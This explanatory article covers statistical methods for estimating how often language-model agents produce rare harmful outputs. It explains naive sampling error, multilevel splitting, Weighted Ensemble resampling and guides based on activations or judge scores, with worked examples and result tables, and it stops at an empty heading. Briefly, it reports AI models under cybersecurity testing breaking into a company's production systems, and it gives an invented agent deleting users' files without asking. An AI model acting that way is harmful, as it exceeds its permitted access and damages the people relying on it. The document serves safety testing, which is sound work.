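# Finding rare harmful behaviours of language-model agents by branching and resampling rollouts

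## Why does ordinary testing miss rare harmful behaviour?

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A language-model agent joins such a model to software that carries out its requests, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Developers test an agent before release by running it on a set of tasks and checking what it did. This works for faults that occur once in ten or a hundred runs, but a test of ordinary size will probably contain no instance of a harmful act that occurs once in a hundred thousand runs, even though users of a popular product may start that many in an hour.

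Physicists, statisticians and engineers have older methods for studying rare events. These methods run more simulations where the event is more likely, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Researchers have begun to apply them to language models, but in most 2026 experiments they measure single responses to a fixed prompt and leave agents for future work.

The way an agent works explains both why ordinary testing misses rare harmful behaviour and how branching and resampling can help find it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software writes the user's request into a prompt, and the model generates a string of tokens that is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software appends the result to the prompt and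 queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the old one, word for word, unless the text grows so long that the software replaces it with a summary.

A *rollout* is one complete run of this kind, from the starting prompt to the end, including tool results. A *prefix* is the part of a rollout produced so far. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for the full record of a run and "outcome" for the final state of the environment. The transcript may not match the outcome. For example, a booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

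Two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. (At "temperature 1" it uses those probabilities unaltered; under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token.) For a single response y to a prompt x, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

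p(y) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Tool results add further randomness to an agent's rollout. A rollout can be rare even if no single step in it is very unlikely. For example, if harmful behaviour requires five wrong steps, and each has a probability of one in ten given the steps before it, the probability of all five is one in 100,000.

The *judge* is the rule, classifier or model that decides which rollouts count as harmful. The *harmful event* is the set of those rollouts, and a *hit* is a sampled rollout in that set. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses text-matching rules, such as whether a response contains a certain swearword. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it counts scores of 0.75 or more as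 harmful. The *target model* is the model under study, with the sampling settings of its deployed version. The rate p is the probability that the judge labels one of its rollouts harmful, whether or not that label is correct.

### The error of naive sampling

The ordinary way to measure p is *naive sampling*: run the target model n times independently, count the hits and divide by n. Give each rollout a score of 1 if it is a hit and 0 if not. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that variance is the typical size of the error, and dividing it by p expresses the error as a fraction of the quantity one wants to know:

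relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) rearrange this formula to show that a relative error of ε requires about (1 − p)/(ε²p) runs.

If p is 1 in 100,000, a million rollouts produce an expected ten hits (np), and the relative error is √(0.99999/10), or about 32%. A tester who sees exactly ten hits can put the rate between roughly 0.5 and 1.8 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a range of nearly a factor of four. Cutting the relative error to 10% takes ten million rollouts. If each rollout lasts ten minutes, a million take nineteen years of machine time.

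When p is small, the factor 1 − p is close to one, so the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. Harmless rollouts use nearly the whole budget but add almost no precision. Xun and colleagues needed at least 500 hits to estimate rates to within 5%. For behaviours as rare as one in 100,000, they therefore drew 50 million responses to each of twenty prompts, a billion in all. This was feasible because the model had only 0.8 billion parameters and no response ran past 50 tokens, but it isn't feasible with a large agent.

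Smaller tests are more likely to miss the behaviour. When p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 rollouts has a 99% chance of producing no hits, and that result only puts an upper limit on the rate.

Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour a small sample misses, for single responses rather than agents. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trick wording. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request sampled at temperature 1, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama's 1.6% on the greedy test but reached only 63.9% after 10,000 samples, a difference the greedy test did not show.

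The comparison mixes two changes, more samples and a different decoding method. It also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a false hit on about 63% of requests. Olmo's low figure under the same judge suggests that the judge's error rate is well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

Models handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. Angell and colleagues note that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, would produce one harmful output a day on average. At 1 in 100,000, it would produce ten. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, needed about a billion tokens for their measurements on a small model. They cite a figure of some 10¹⁵ tokens a month for Google's Gemini, which would process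 a billion in two or three seconds at that rate. Even a single incident can be serious. In July 2026, as Xun and colleagues recount, OpenAI models being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Three aims that look like one

A tester looking for rare failures may want a single example to prove that the model can produce the behaviour. She may instead want to know the rate p, or to collect a representative set of the harmful rollouts the model would actually produce, so she can learn what they have in common and what would prevent them.

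Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars separated such tasks years ago. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines *falsification* as finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate a safety property, and *failure probability estimation* as computing the chance of a violation when disturbances occur as often as they naturally would. An intermediate task is to find the most likely failure. Dorman and colleagues similarly distinguish estimating the probability of rare events in language models from exploring what those events look like.

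The third aim needs an exact target. The *tail distribution* is the target model's own distribution over rollouts, restricted to the harmful event E:

p(y | E) = p(y) · 1[y ∈ E] / p(E)

The symbol 1[y ∈ E] equals 1 if the rollout y is a hit and 0 otherwise, so every harmless rollout gets probability zero. Dividing by p(E), which is the rate p, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. If one harmful rollout is twice as likely as another under the target model, it is still twice as likely under the tail distribution. Xun and colleagues call this distribution the behaviour posterior.

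An invented example shows how the aims differ. Suppose an agent that tidies disks sometimes deletes files the user wanted. In a million rollouts, it does this six times because it misreads a path, three times because it relies on an out-of-date file listing, and once because it skips an instruction to ask first. The rate is 1 in 100,000, and the tail distribution is 60% misread paths, 30% out-of-date listings and 10% skipped instructions.

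A search that always ends at a skipped instruction achieves the first aim, but it gives no rate, and a developer who repaired only that fault would leave nine-tenths of the harm in place. Another method might produce the three kinds of harm in equal numbers. If we know how much it over-produces each kind, we can recover the correct rate, but anyone who reads the raw hits will think skipped instructions are three times as common as they are. A random selection of confirmed incidents from users' logs has the right mixture, but it gives no rate without a count of the harmless runs. Naive sampling serves all three aims but needs a very large number of rollouts. Even a million would leave a 37% chance of finding no skipped instructions.

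*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system in which ordinary simulation had found no failures. Adaptive Stress Testing found failures with very few simulations, but they tended to all follow one pattern. Diffusion-based Failure Sampling needed more computation and found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly reports that falsification methods in general tend to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

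Language models offer a plainer example, again with single responses. One prompt in *PosteriorBench* asks what "get sandbagged" means, and the small model's answer contains the swearword about once in 18,000 samples. When the model is sampled normally, a response with the swearword is an ordinary attempt at a definition that happens to include it. A system prompt chosen to bring out profanity produced an insult followed by nonsense about the woods, and altering the model's internal activations produced near-gibberish. All three responses contain the swearword, but the last two are of little use for understanding how this model comes to swear at people who ask about idioms.

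Representative examples of a rare behaviour can be more useful than an estimate of its rate. Dorman and colleagues looked for unusually hard-to-read passages from a model that writes children's stories. When they sampled towards high difficulty scores, the extreme cases were mostly a syllable repeated dozens of times, and hardly any were sophisticated prose. These examples suggested a simple filter that counts repeated tokens, which an estimate of the rate could not have suggested.

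### Copies, weights and unbiased estimates

*Branching*, which the older literature calls splitting, copies a prefix and continues each copy with its own random draws. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) summarises the classical form, which copies a simulated path whenever it reaches one of a series of intermediate levels on the way to the rare event. *Resampling* replaces a whole set of prefixes with a new set drawn from the old one, in which some prefixes appear several times and others drop out. Bréhier and colleagues analyse a similar procedure, which in each round discards the few simulations that have got least far and replaces them with new ones that have got further than the discarded ones did.

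Copying inflates the number of hits, so the tester gives each retained rollout a *weight*, the share of probability it represents. If she splits one prefix into ten copies, each copy carries a tenth of the original weight, and she estimates p by adding up the weights of the hits instead of counting them. Weights also let her draw rollouts from a different model, a *proposal* that misbehaves more readily. Each rollout then receives the weight p(y)/q(y), its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal. A harmful rollout that is a thousand times more likely under the proposal counts as a thousandth of a hit.

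Done correctly, this gives an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that it equals the true rate on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. A single unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate. Naive sampling is also unbiased, but if the true rate p is 1 in 100,000 and each test has 1,000 rollouts, about 99 tests in 100 give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the others give 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high.

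*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) points out that it is easy to construct cases in which a weighted estimate from a badly chosen proposal is much worse than one from ordinary sampling. This happens when the proposal seldom produces some outcomes, which therefore carry very large weights. Most repetitions miss these outcomes and give estimates that are too low, while the occasional repetition that catches one gives an estimate that is far too high. An unbiased estimate of the rate also doesn't guarantee that the hits are varied. Ten hits that all grew from one early prefix may carry the right total weight and still show only one of the ways in which the agent goes wrong.

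## How can copying partial rollouts reveal rare harm without distorting its probability?

Harmful rollouts usually begin with a less rare event. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder may first misread a path, then write a delete command containing it, and then run the command without checking. If one rollout in ten contains a misread path, a tester can easily collect hundreds of these rollouts and use the rest of her budget to see what happens after the misreading. *Multilevel splitting* uses this idea to estimate the rate of harm.

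Let A₁ be the set of rollouts that reach the first stage, A₂ the set that also reach the second, and so on up to A_K, the harmful event itself. Each set lies inside the one before it, so the rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · … · P(A_K | A_{K−1})

Each factor can be far larger than p, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate it. In *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints*, Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang (2026) credit Kahn and Harris (1951) with the method. Zhang and colleagues apply it outside language models, to search for cause-and-effect diagrams that fit a dataset and imply an unusually large effect.

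To use splitting on a language model, the tester needs a *progress score*, a number she can compute from a prefix and that tends to rise as the rollout gets closer to harm. She also needs a series of thresholds on that score, called levels. She starts a set of prefixes, continues each with the target model and keeps those that pass the first level. She then copies the survivors until the set is back to its original size, and repeats these steps for each later level. Her estimate of p is the product of the fractions that passed each level.

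### An idealised example

In an example with 1,000 prefixes and five stages, each a fifth of a rollout long, any prefix has a 0.1 probability of passing any stage. About 100 prefixes survive each stage. The tester then copies each survivor ten times and divides its weight among the copies.

| Stage | Prefixes continued | Weight of each | Expected to pass | Total weight that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
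| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.00001 |

The procedure ends with about 100 hits, and their weights add up to 1 in 100,000. If the tester had ignored the weights and counted hits in the final set, she would have estimated the rate as 1 in 10.

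The fraction that passes a single stage has a relative error of √(0.9/100), or about 9.5%, by the formula for naive sampling. The squared relative errors of the five stages very nearly add, so the product of the five fractions has a relative error of √(5 × 0.009), or about 21%. The model generates a fifth of a rollout 1,000 times in each stage, which adds up to the equivalent of 1,000 complete rollouts. Naive sampling would need about 2.2 million rollouts for the same precision.

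This saving of more than two thousandfold assumes that all prefixes at a level have the same chance of ending in harm. The *prefix value* is the probability that a rollout ends in a hit if the target model continues from that prefix. In the example, every prefix that passes the first stage has a value of exactly 1 in 10,000, so the tester can copy any of them without affecting the estimate.

Real prefixes differ in how likely they are to lead to harm. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the prefixes that pass the first stage can lead to harm, and that each of those has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but the first stage now yields, on average, only one such prefix. In 37% of repetitions it yields none, and the estimate is then zero however many copies the tester makes afterwards. Variation in the number of these prefixes alone produces a relative error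 of about 100%, and cutting it to 21% would take more than twenty times as many prefixes. Most of the harmful rollouts found would also share one or two openings.

### Letting the sample set the levels

A tester rarely knows in advance where to set the levels. If a level is too high, no prefix passes and the estimate is zero. If the levels are too close together, she redraws the set more often than necessary, and each redraw adds some random error.

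Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels from the sample's scores. In the version that Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang use, the tester chooses the fraction that should survive each round, say a tenth. She scores the whole population, places the next level at the 90th percentile of the scores (or at the final target, if that is lower), and records the fraction at or above it. She then draws a new population of the original size from the survivors, with replacement, and starts the next round. The estimate is again the product of the recorded fractions. Reaching a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes five rounds if a tenth survive each round, or about seventeen if half do.

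Copies are useful only if they later differ. Zhang and colleagues copy complete diagrams, which have nothing left to generate, so after each redraw they make random changes to every copy, using an accept-or-reject rule that keeps the population close to the right distribution above the current level. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, face the same problem when they apply adaptive splitting to small language models. They estimate how often a given token becomes the model's most probable next token on random input, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They copy and perturb the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and do not sample responses or agent rollouts.

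Parulekar and Liu point out that adaptive splitting is unbiased in its idealised form. Their own version perturbs activations using a fitted approximation of the activation distribution, so it is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is accurate. Copying unfinished rollouts needs no such approximation, because two copies of a prefix diverge as soon as the target model continues them, and each continuation comes from exactly the distribution the tester wants to measure.

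However, the product formula for splitting requires every harmful rollout to pass through every level. A progress score for text seldom guarantees this, because a response may look innocent for two hundred tokens and turn harmful in the last twenty. If the tester checks scores after a fixed number of tokens and drops every prefix below the level, her estimate omits the harm those prefixes would have reached later and is too low on average.

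### The Weighted Ensemble algorithm

A related method avoids this loss by keeping some prefixes at every score. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to one another. Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They tested it only on single responses to fixed prompts, not on agents. The algorithm goes as follows.

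1. Start N copies of the prompt, each with weight 1/N.
2. Let the target model continue every prefix to the next checkpoint, which may be a fixed number of tokens away. The weights stay as they are.
3. Sort the prefixes into bins, so that prefixes with similar prospects of ending in harm fall together as far as the tester can tell.
4. Decide how many prefixes each bin will hold next. Every occupied bin must get at least one, and the total must remain N. Liu and colleagues give each occupied bin about the same number.
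5. Within each bin, draw that many prefixes with replacement, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the prefixes drawn.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint. Then judge the finished responses and add up the weights of the hits, without a final redraw.

Resampling makes several copies of the prefixes in bins that held few, and removes some from crowded bins. The target model still generates every token, so no second model needs training.

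The bins can change between checkpoints. Early in a response, Liu and colleagues group prefixes whose internal activations are similar. Later they group prefixes by the harm classifier's score for the text so far. Most prefixes are harmless and score low, so equal-width bins would waste resolution on low scores. Liu and colleagues therefore place boundaries at the median of the current scores, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th and so on, halving the share of prefixes above each successive boundary. They also add some fixed boundaries near the threshold for harm.

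### Why no choice of bins biases the estimate

Suppose ten prefixes reach a checkpoint, each with weight 0.1. Eight look ordinary and go into one bin, with a total weight of 0.8. The other two look promising and go into a second bin, with a total weight of 0.2. Resampling then leaves five prefixes in each bin, which share that bin's weight equally. Each ordinary prefix gets 0.8/5 = 0.16, and each promising one gets 0.2/5 = 0.04. The total weight is still 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.04 = 1, and the promising bin now has five prefixes instead of two with the same total probability of 0.2.

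Suppose the two promising prefixes, A and B, have values of 3% and 1%, and the ordinary ones 0.1% each. Before the redraw, the promising bin contributes 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.004 to the probability of harm. Each of its five new prefixes is equally likely to be a copy of A or B, so its average value is 2%, and the five together contribute 5 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.004 on average. A single redraw could give five copies of A, which would contribute 0.006, or five copies of B, which would contribute 0.002, but these differences average out over many redraws. The ordinary prefixes all have the same value, so the redraw doesn't change their bin's contribution.

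The general proof tracks the sum S = Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ through the whole run, where wᵢ is the weight of prefix i, ψᵢ is its value, and the sum is over all prefixes. S is the total probability of harm that the set of prefixes represents.

At the start, every prefix is just the prompt. Its value is p, so S equals p. Continuing a prefix leaves S unchanged on average: a prefix with a value of 2% may rise to 10% or fall to zero, but over the model's own random draws the new value averages 2%. The redraw also leaves S unchanged on average. If a bin has total weight W and receives n new prefixes, its expected contribution afterwards is

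n · (W/n) · Σ (wᵢ/W) · ψᵢ = Σ wᵢψᵢ

where the sums run over the old prefixes in the bin. The factors n and W cancel, and the right-hand side is what the bin contributed before. At the end, a finished response has a value of 1 if it is a hit and 0 if it isn't, so S has become the sum of the weights of the hits, which is the estimate. Its average over many repetitions is therefore p.

This argument does not depend on how good the bins are. The tester may change them at every checkpoint or base them on the prefixes she has just seen, provided that she uses only information available at that point and keeps at least one prefix in every occupied bin. Even random bins give an unbiased estimate, though in tests by Liu and colleagues, most runs with random bins found no hits.

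### What determines the error

Bad bins do their damage through the variance. For any number of prefixes, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σₖ E[ Σᵢ wᵢ² Uᵢ ] + Σₖ E[ Σ_b (W_b² / n_b) V_b ]

The outer sums run over the stages of generation, and E is an average over repetitions. Uᵢ is the variance of the value that prefix i will have after its next continuation. It is large when the next few tokens could determine whether the response turns harmful. V_b is the variance of the values within bin b, W_b is the bin's weight, and n_b is the number of prefixes allocated to it. The first term therefore comes from continuing prefixes, and the second from redrawing within bins whose prefixes differ in value. Weights are squared, so uncertainty about one heavy prefix adds much more variance than the same uncertainty about several light ones.

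The ten prefixes above illustrate both terms. If the model now runs every prefix to the end without a redraw, the variance of the tester's estimate, given these ten prefixes, is about 4.7 in 10,000. The redraw described above lowers it to 2.8 in 10,000, a reduction of 39%, because the prefixes most likely to lead to harm now carry small weights. Suppose instead that she sorts badly, putting A in a bin with seven ordinary prefixes and B in a bin with the eighth. The estimate is still unbiased, but A now has an even chance of dropping out of the set, and any copy that survives carries weight 0.16. The variance rises to 6.3 in 10,000, which is 35% higher than without a redraw.

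When N is large, the variance of the whole procedure is close to σ²/N, where σ² is a constant that depends on the bins:

σ² = U₀ + Σₖ Σ_b (π_b² / α_b) · (U_b + V_b)

U₀ is the variance from the first continuation, before any sorting. The sum over k covers the checkpoints at which the tester redraws. π_b is the probability that the target model produces a prefix in bin b, α_b is the share of the N prefixes that the bin receives, and U_b is the average of the continuation variances in the bin. The Weighted Ensemble method therefore beats naive sampling, whose variance is p(1 − p)/N, only if

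σ² < p(1 − p)

and the ratio p(1 − p)/σ² tells the tester how many naive rollouts each of her prefixes is worth. The comparison is fair in terms of generated text, since carrying N prefixes to full length takes about as many tokens as N naive rollouts, though scoring the prefixes adds some cost.

More bins don't necessarily help. The best share of prefixes for a bin is proportional to π_b√(U_b + V_b), which the tester can't calculate because it depends on the unknown prefix values. Under the simpler rule of equal shares, doubling the number of bins reduces the checkpoint's contribution to the variance only if the finer sorting more than halves the sum of π_b²(U_b + V_b). Liu and colleagues work out the case where the finer sorting adds no information. If a tester splits off 1% of the probability into a separate bin whose prefixes are no more informative than the rest, half her prefixes go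 to that 1%, and the checkpoint's contribution nearly doubles.

The large-sample formula also assumes that the tester fixes the bins in advance. Liu and colleagues use clusters of activations as bins, and these depend on the prefixes in each run, so they treat the formula as an approximation for diagnosing their method. They also prove a cruder result, that the variance is at most K/(2aN), where K is the number of stages and a is the smallest share of prefixes that any bin receives. This shows that the estimate converges to p as N grows, but gives little information about how fast. With ten stages, ten equal bins and the 14,336 prefixes they used in some tests, the bound allows a typical error of 0.06, thousands of times larger than a rate of 1 in 100,000.

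Actual gains have been far below the idealised two thousandfold. On one prompt with a harm rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best configuration in the main comparison by Liu and colleagues was 2.2 times as efficient as naive sampling. Sorting by the harm score alone was less efficient than naive sampling. Even the best configuration had a typical error in a single run of about one and a half times the harm rate.

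### Reusing the rollouts when the definition of harm widens

Developers revise their definitions of harm. After a test, a company might decide that a response it had counted as rude should count as abusive. With naive sampling, it can judge the stored responses again under the new definition. It can do the same with the Weighted Ensemble method, because the weighted responses represent everything the target model might produce, including harmless text. The company then adds up the weights of the responses that now count as harmful. This estimate is still unbiased, because the proof of unbiasedness holds for any choice of bins, including bins chosen for the old definition.

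The new definition must not depend on the responses the developer is about to judge again. If she reads them, notices an odd remark and redefines harm to include it, the estimate will tend to be too high. This also happens with naive sampling, but the error can be worse when rollouts are copied, because a single response from a thinly sampled bin may carry a large weight.

Methods that sample from a proposal have more trouble with a wider definition. The ideal proposal for the original harmful event produces only responses that belong to it, so it never produces the newly included ones, and no weighting can recover what the sample doesn't contain. A learned proposal is less extreme, and Liu and colleagues derive how much its error must grow. Let ρ be the newly included share of the revised harm, η the probability that the old proposal produces a newly included response, and N the number of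 samples. The squared relative error is then at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N

If half of the revised harm is new and the old proposal produces this new harm once in 10,000 samples, an estimate from 4,096 samples has a relative error of at least 78%. Most sets of 4,096 samples will contain none of the new harm.

To test this, Liu and colleagues used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and a classifier that scores each story's toxicity. They set up every method to estimate how often one opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest, leads to a score of at least 5, then reused the same samples for lower thresholds. They compared Weighted Ensemble with LMTailRisk, the method of Angell and colleagues, and Twisted SMC, which trains a guide to steer generation towards the harmful event. LMTailRisk and Twisted SMC each used 10,240 of their 14,336 samples for training and the other 4,096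 for the estimate. The table gives harmful stories per 100,000, averaged over repeated runs, and includes two of the four Weighted Ensemble configurations they report.

| Method | Score ≥ 5 (original) | Score ≥ 4.5 | Score ≥ 4 | Score ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling, about a million stories | 4.39 | 6.58 | 12.2 | 28.9 |
| Twisted SMC | 4.72 | 5.53 | 7.65 | 11.3 |
| LMTailRisk | 4.53 | 5.25 | 7.79 | 12.1 |
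| Weighted Ensemble, harm score only | 4.41 | 6.95 | 11.8 | 33.0 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then harm score | 4.23 | 6.77 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

At the original threshold, all the methods give estimates close to the reference figure. At the lowest threshold, Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk miss about 60% of the harm, while the estimates from the two Weighted Ensemble configurations are 14% too high and 1% too low.

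The reference is itself uncertain, so an agreement to within 1% is partly luck. A million stories at the original rate contain only 46 hits, which gives a relative error of about 15%, so the small differences in the first column are not meaningful. At the lowest threshold the reference has about 300 hits and an error of about 6%, which is far too small to explain the shortfall of the two proposal methods.

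Lowering a threshold is also a small change of definition. Stories that score 3 or 4 for toxicity resemble those that score 5, and the bins had already directed extra samples towards them. If a developer instead used the same stored stories to estimate how often the model gives dangerous medical advice, the estimate would still be unbiased. But the bins would not have been designed to find such advice, so the estimate could easily be less precise than one from the same number of naive samples.

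## How can one tell early that a rollout is heading for harm?

Testers can seldom tell how a half-written response will end, so they need a progress score to identify, before any harm is visible, the prefixes most likely to lead to it.

### The ideal guide

The best guide is the prefix value itself, the probability that the target model will go on from a prefix to a hit. A tester who knew every value could even do without copies. Writing ψ for the value, she would generate each token with the altered probability

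p*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)

Suppose a half-written response has a value of 1%, meaning a 1% chance of ending in harm. The model has a 5% chance of writing "Sure" next, which would raise the value to 10%. The altered probability of "Sure" is 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.01, or 50%. Choosing every token with probabilities altered this way always produces a harmful response, and that response is an exact draw from the tail distribution.

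Nobody knows these values. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the value before the model has written anything is the rate p, so a tester who could calculate it would already have her answer. The value of a later prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities, and each of those values is a similar average, down to the last token. Even GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens.

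The Weighted Ensemble method only needs a score that puts prefixes with similar values in the same bin, so a score that is always a thousand times too high works as well as the exact value.

### Four stand-ins

The simplest way to estimate how harmful a rollout will become is to have the judge score the unfinished text. This needs no training and matches the definition of harm. But the score measures only the harm already in the text, and early in a response most prefixes contain none. Two prefixes can therefore get the same score even if one is much more likely to lead to harm. The score becomes more useful as the response goes on.

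The model's internal activations (hidden states) may contain information that the text doesn't yet show. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which activations predicted safety properties of a response soon after it began. They therefore form their early bins by clustering activations with k-means, which needs no labelled examples. Outside testers of commercial models usually can't read activations. For such models, Liu and colleagues suggest clustering the output of a separate text-embedding model, but leave testing this to future work.

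A tester could also train a predictor of the prefix value on finished rollouts. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes such a predictor and adds it to the estimator that Dorman and colleagues use for rare events. A predictor can memorise the endings of the rollouts it learned from, which biases an estimate made from the same rollouts. The method avoids this by cross-fitting, which means splitting the rollouts into groups and scoring each group with a predictor trained on the others.

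Yang and colleagues object that a predictor needs hits to learn from, and ordinary sampling gives few when harm is rare. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, collecting 1,000 hits takes about 100 million rollouts, and counting those hits would already give the rate to within about 3%. Sampling from a more harmful proposal model gives more hits. *Estimating Great Expectations* then weights each rollout's training loss by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal, so that the predictor learns probabilities under the target model.

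A tester can measure a prefix's value directly by running several short trial continuations from it with the target model and counting how many end in harm. With 100 trials, a prefix with a value of 1% has a 63% chance of producing at least one hit, and a prefix with a value of 0.1% has a 10% chance. That separates the two fairly well, but 100 trials per prefix would use up most budgets and would almost never distinguish a value of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Trials are more practical late in a rollout, when the remaining text is short and the values that matter are larger. The tester must also generate the real continuation afresh, because keeping whichever trial ended in harm would make her estimate too high.

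### Judge scores and activations compared

Liu and colleagues compared several of these guides on TinyStories-33M, the small story-writing model, using single responses to a fixed prompt for a story that begins with a girl finding a huge cabinet in her living room. About a million naive samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 prefixes, and they report results over 40 repetitions.

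The hybrid guide switches from activations to the judge's score at the eighth checkpoint. The table shows three versions, which take the activations from different places. The naive sampling row is calculated from the reference rate for the same budget.

| Guide | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Relative error of the average | Runs that found nothing | Gain over naive sampling |
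|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | n/a | 84% | 1 |
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Hybrid, latest token, layer 3 | 1.19 | 2.93 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid, latest token, layer 3 and final layer | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Hybrid, average over all tokens, layer 4 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.16 |

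The gain is the squared ratio of naive sampling's spread to the guide's, so the best hybrid's gain is (2.94/2.00)², or 2.16. Estimating this rate to within 10% would take about 8 million naive samples, or 3.7 million prefixes with the best guide. Even with that guide, the spread exceeds the average, and an estimate from a single run of this size could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

The relative errors in the table exaggerate the differences between guides. The reference rate is based on only 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000. The Weighted Ensemble estimates are all unbiased, so their averages would converge to the same value with enough repetitions. The averages for the judge's score and the best hybrid have standard errors of about 0.8 and 0.3, so the gap between 1.86 and 1.29 could be due to chance.

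The spreads are better evidence but still rough, because a few high estimates largely determine each one. The best hybrid was also the best of several versions tried. Its true gain could plausibly be close to one, or above three. The shares of Weighted Ensemble runs that found nothing are all multiples of 1/34, which 40 runs could not produce, so some runs may be missing from that column.

Resampling by the judge's score found toxic stories in nearly every run but was less than half as efficient as naive sampling. It probably found the stories that turn toxic early and gave them tiny weights, while stories that stay harmless until late remained in crowded, low-scoring bins with large weights. When one of these heavily weighted stories did end in harm, the estimate jumped. Finding toxic stories in most runs is therefore a poor sign that the estimate is accurate.

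Activations seem to help with these late-turning stories. Liu and colleagues estimated that the hybrid guides added substantially less variance than the judge's score at most checkpoints. But the latest token's activations in layer 3 gave no gain. The average over all tokens in the final layer was comparatively reliable across the study's story prompts.

They then used that version on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger, safety-trained model, with prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. These results also concern single responses. They ran each method five times with 1,024 samples per run, and used 10,000 naive samples as the reference. The table gives the relative error of each method's average. The last column gives the calculated typical error from averaging five naive runs of the same size.

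| Category | Reference rate | Hybrid | Judge's score only | LMTailRisk | Twisted SMC | Naive sampling (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 13.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 54.4% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 15.8% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 79.3% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 25.6% | 61.2% | 128.8% | 100% | 28% |

The hybrid guide beats the other three methods in every category, but naive sampling would probably have done better in the first two and about as well in the third. These harms occur in between one in 400 and one in 26 responses, often enough for naive sampling to work well. The experiment supports using activations alongside the judge's score on a modern model, but it gives little evidence that the method saves samples on such a model, and none about harms as rare as one in 100,000.

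### How errors in the guide limit accuracy

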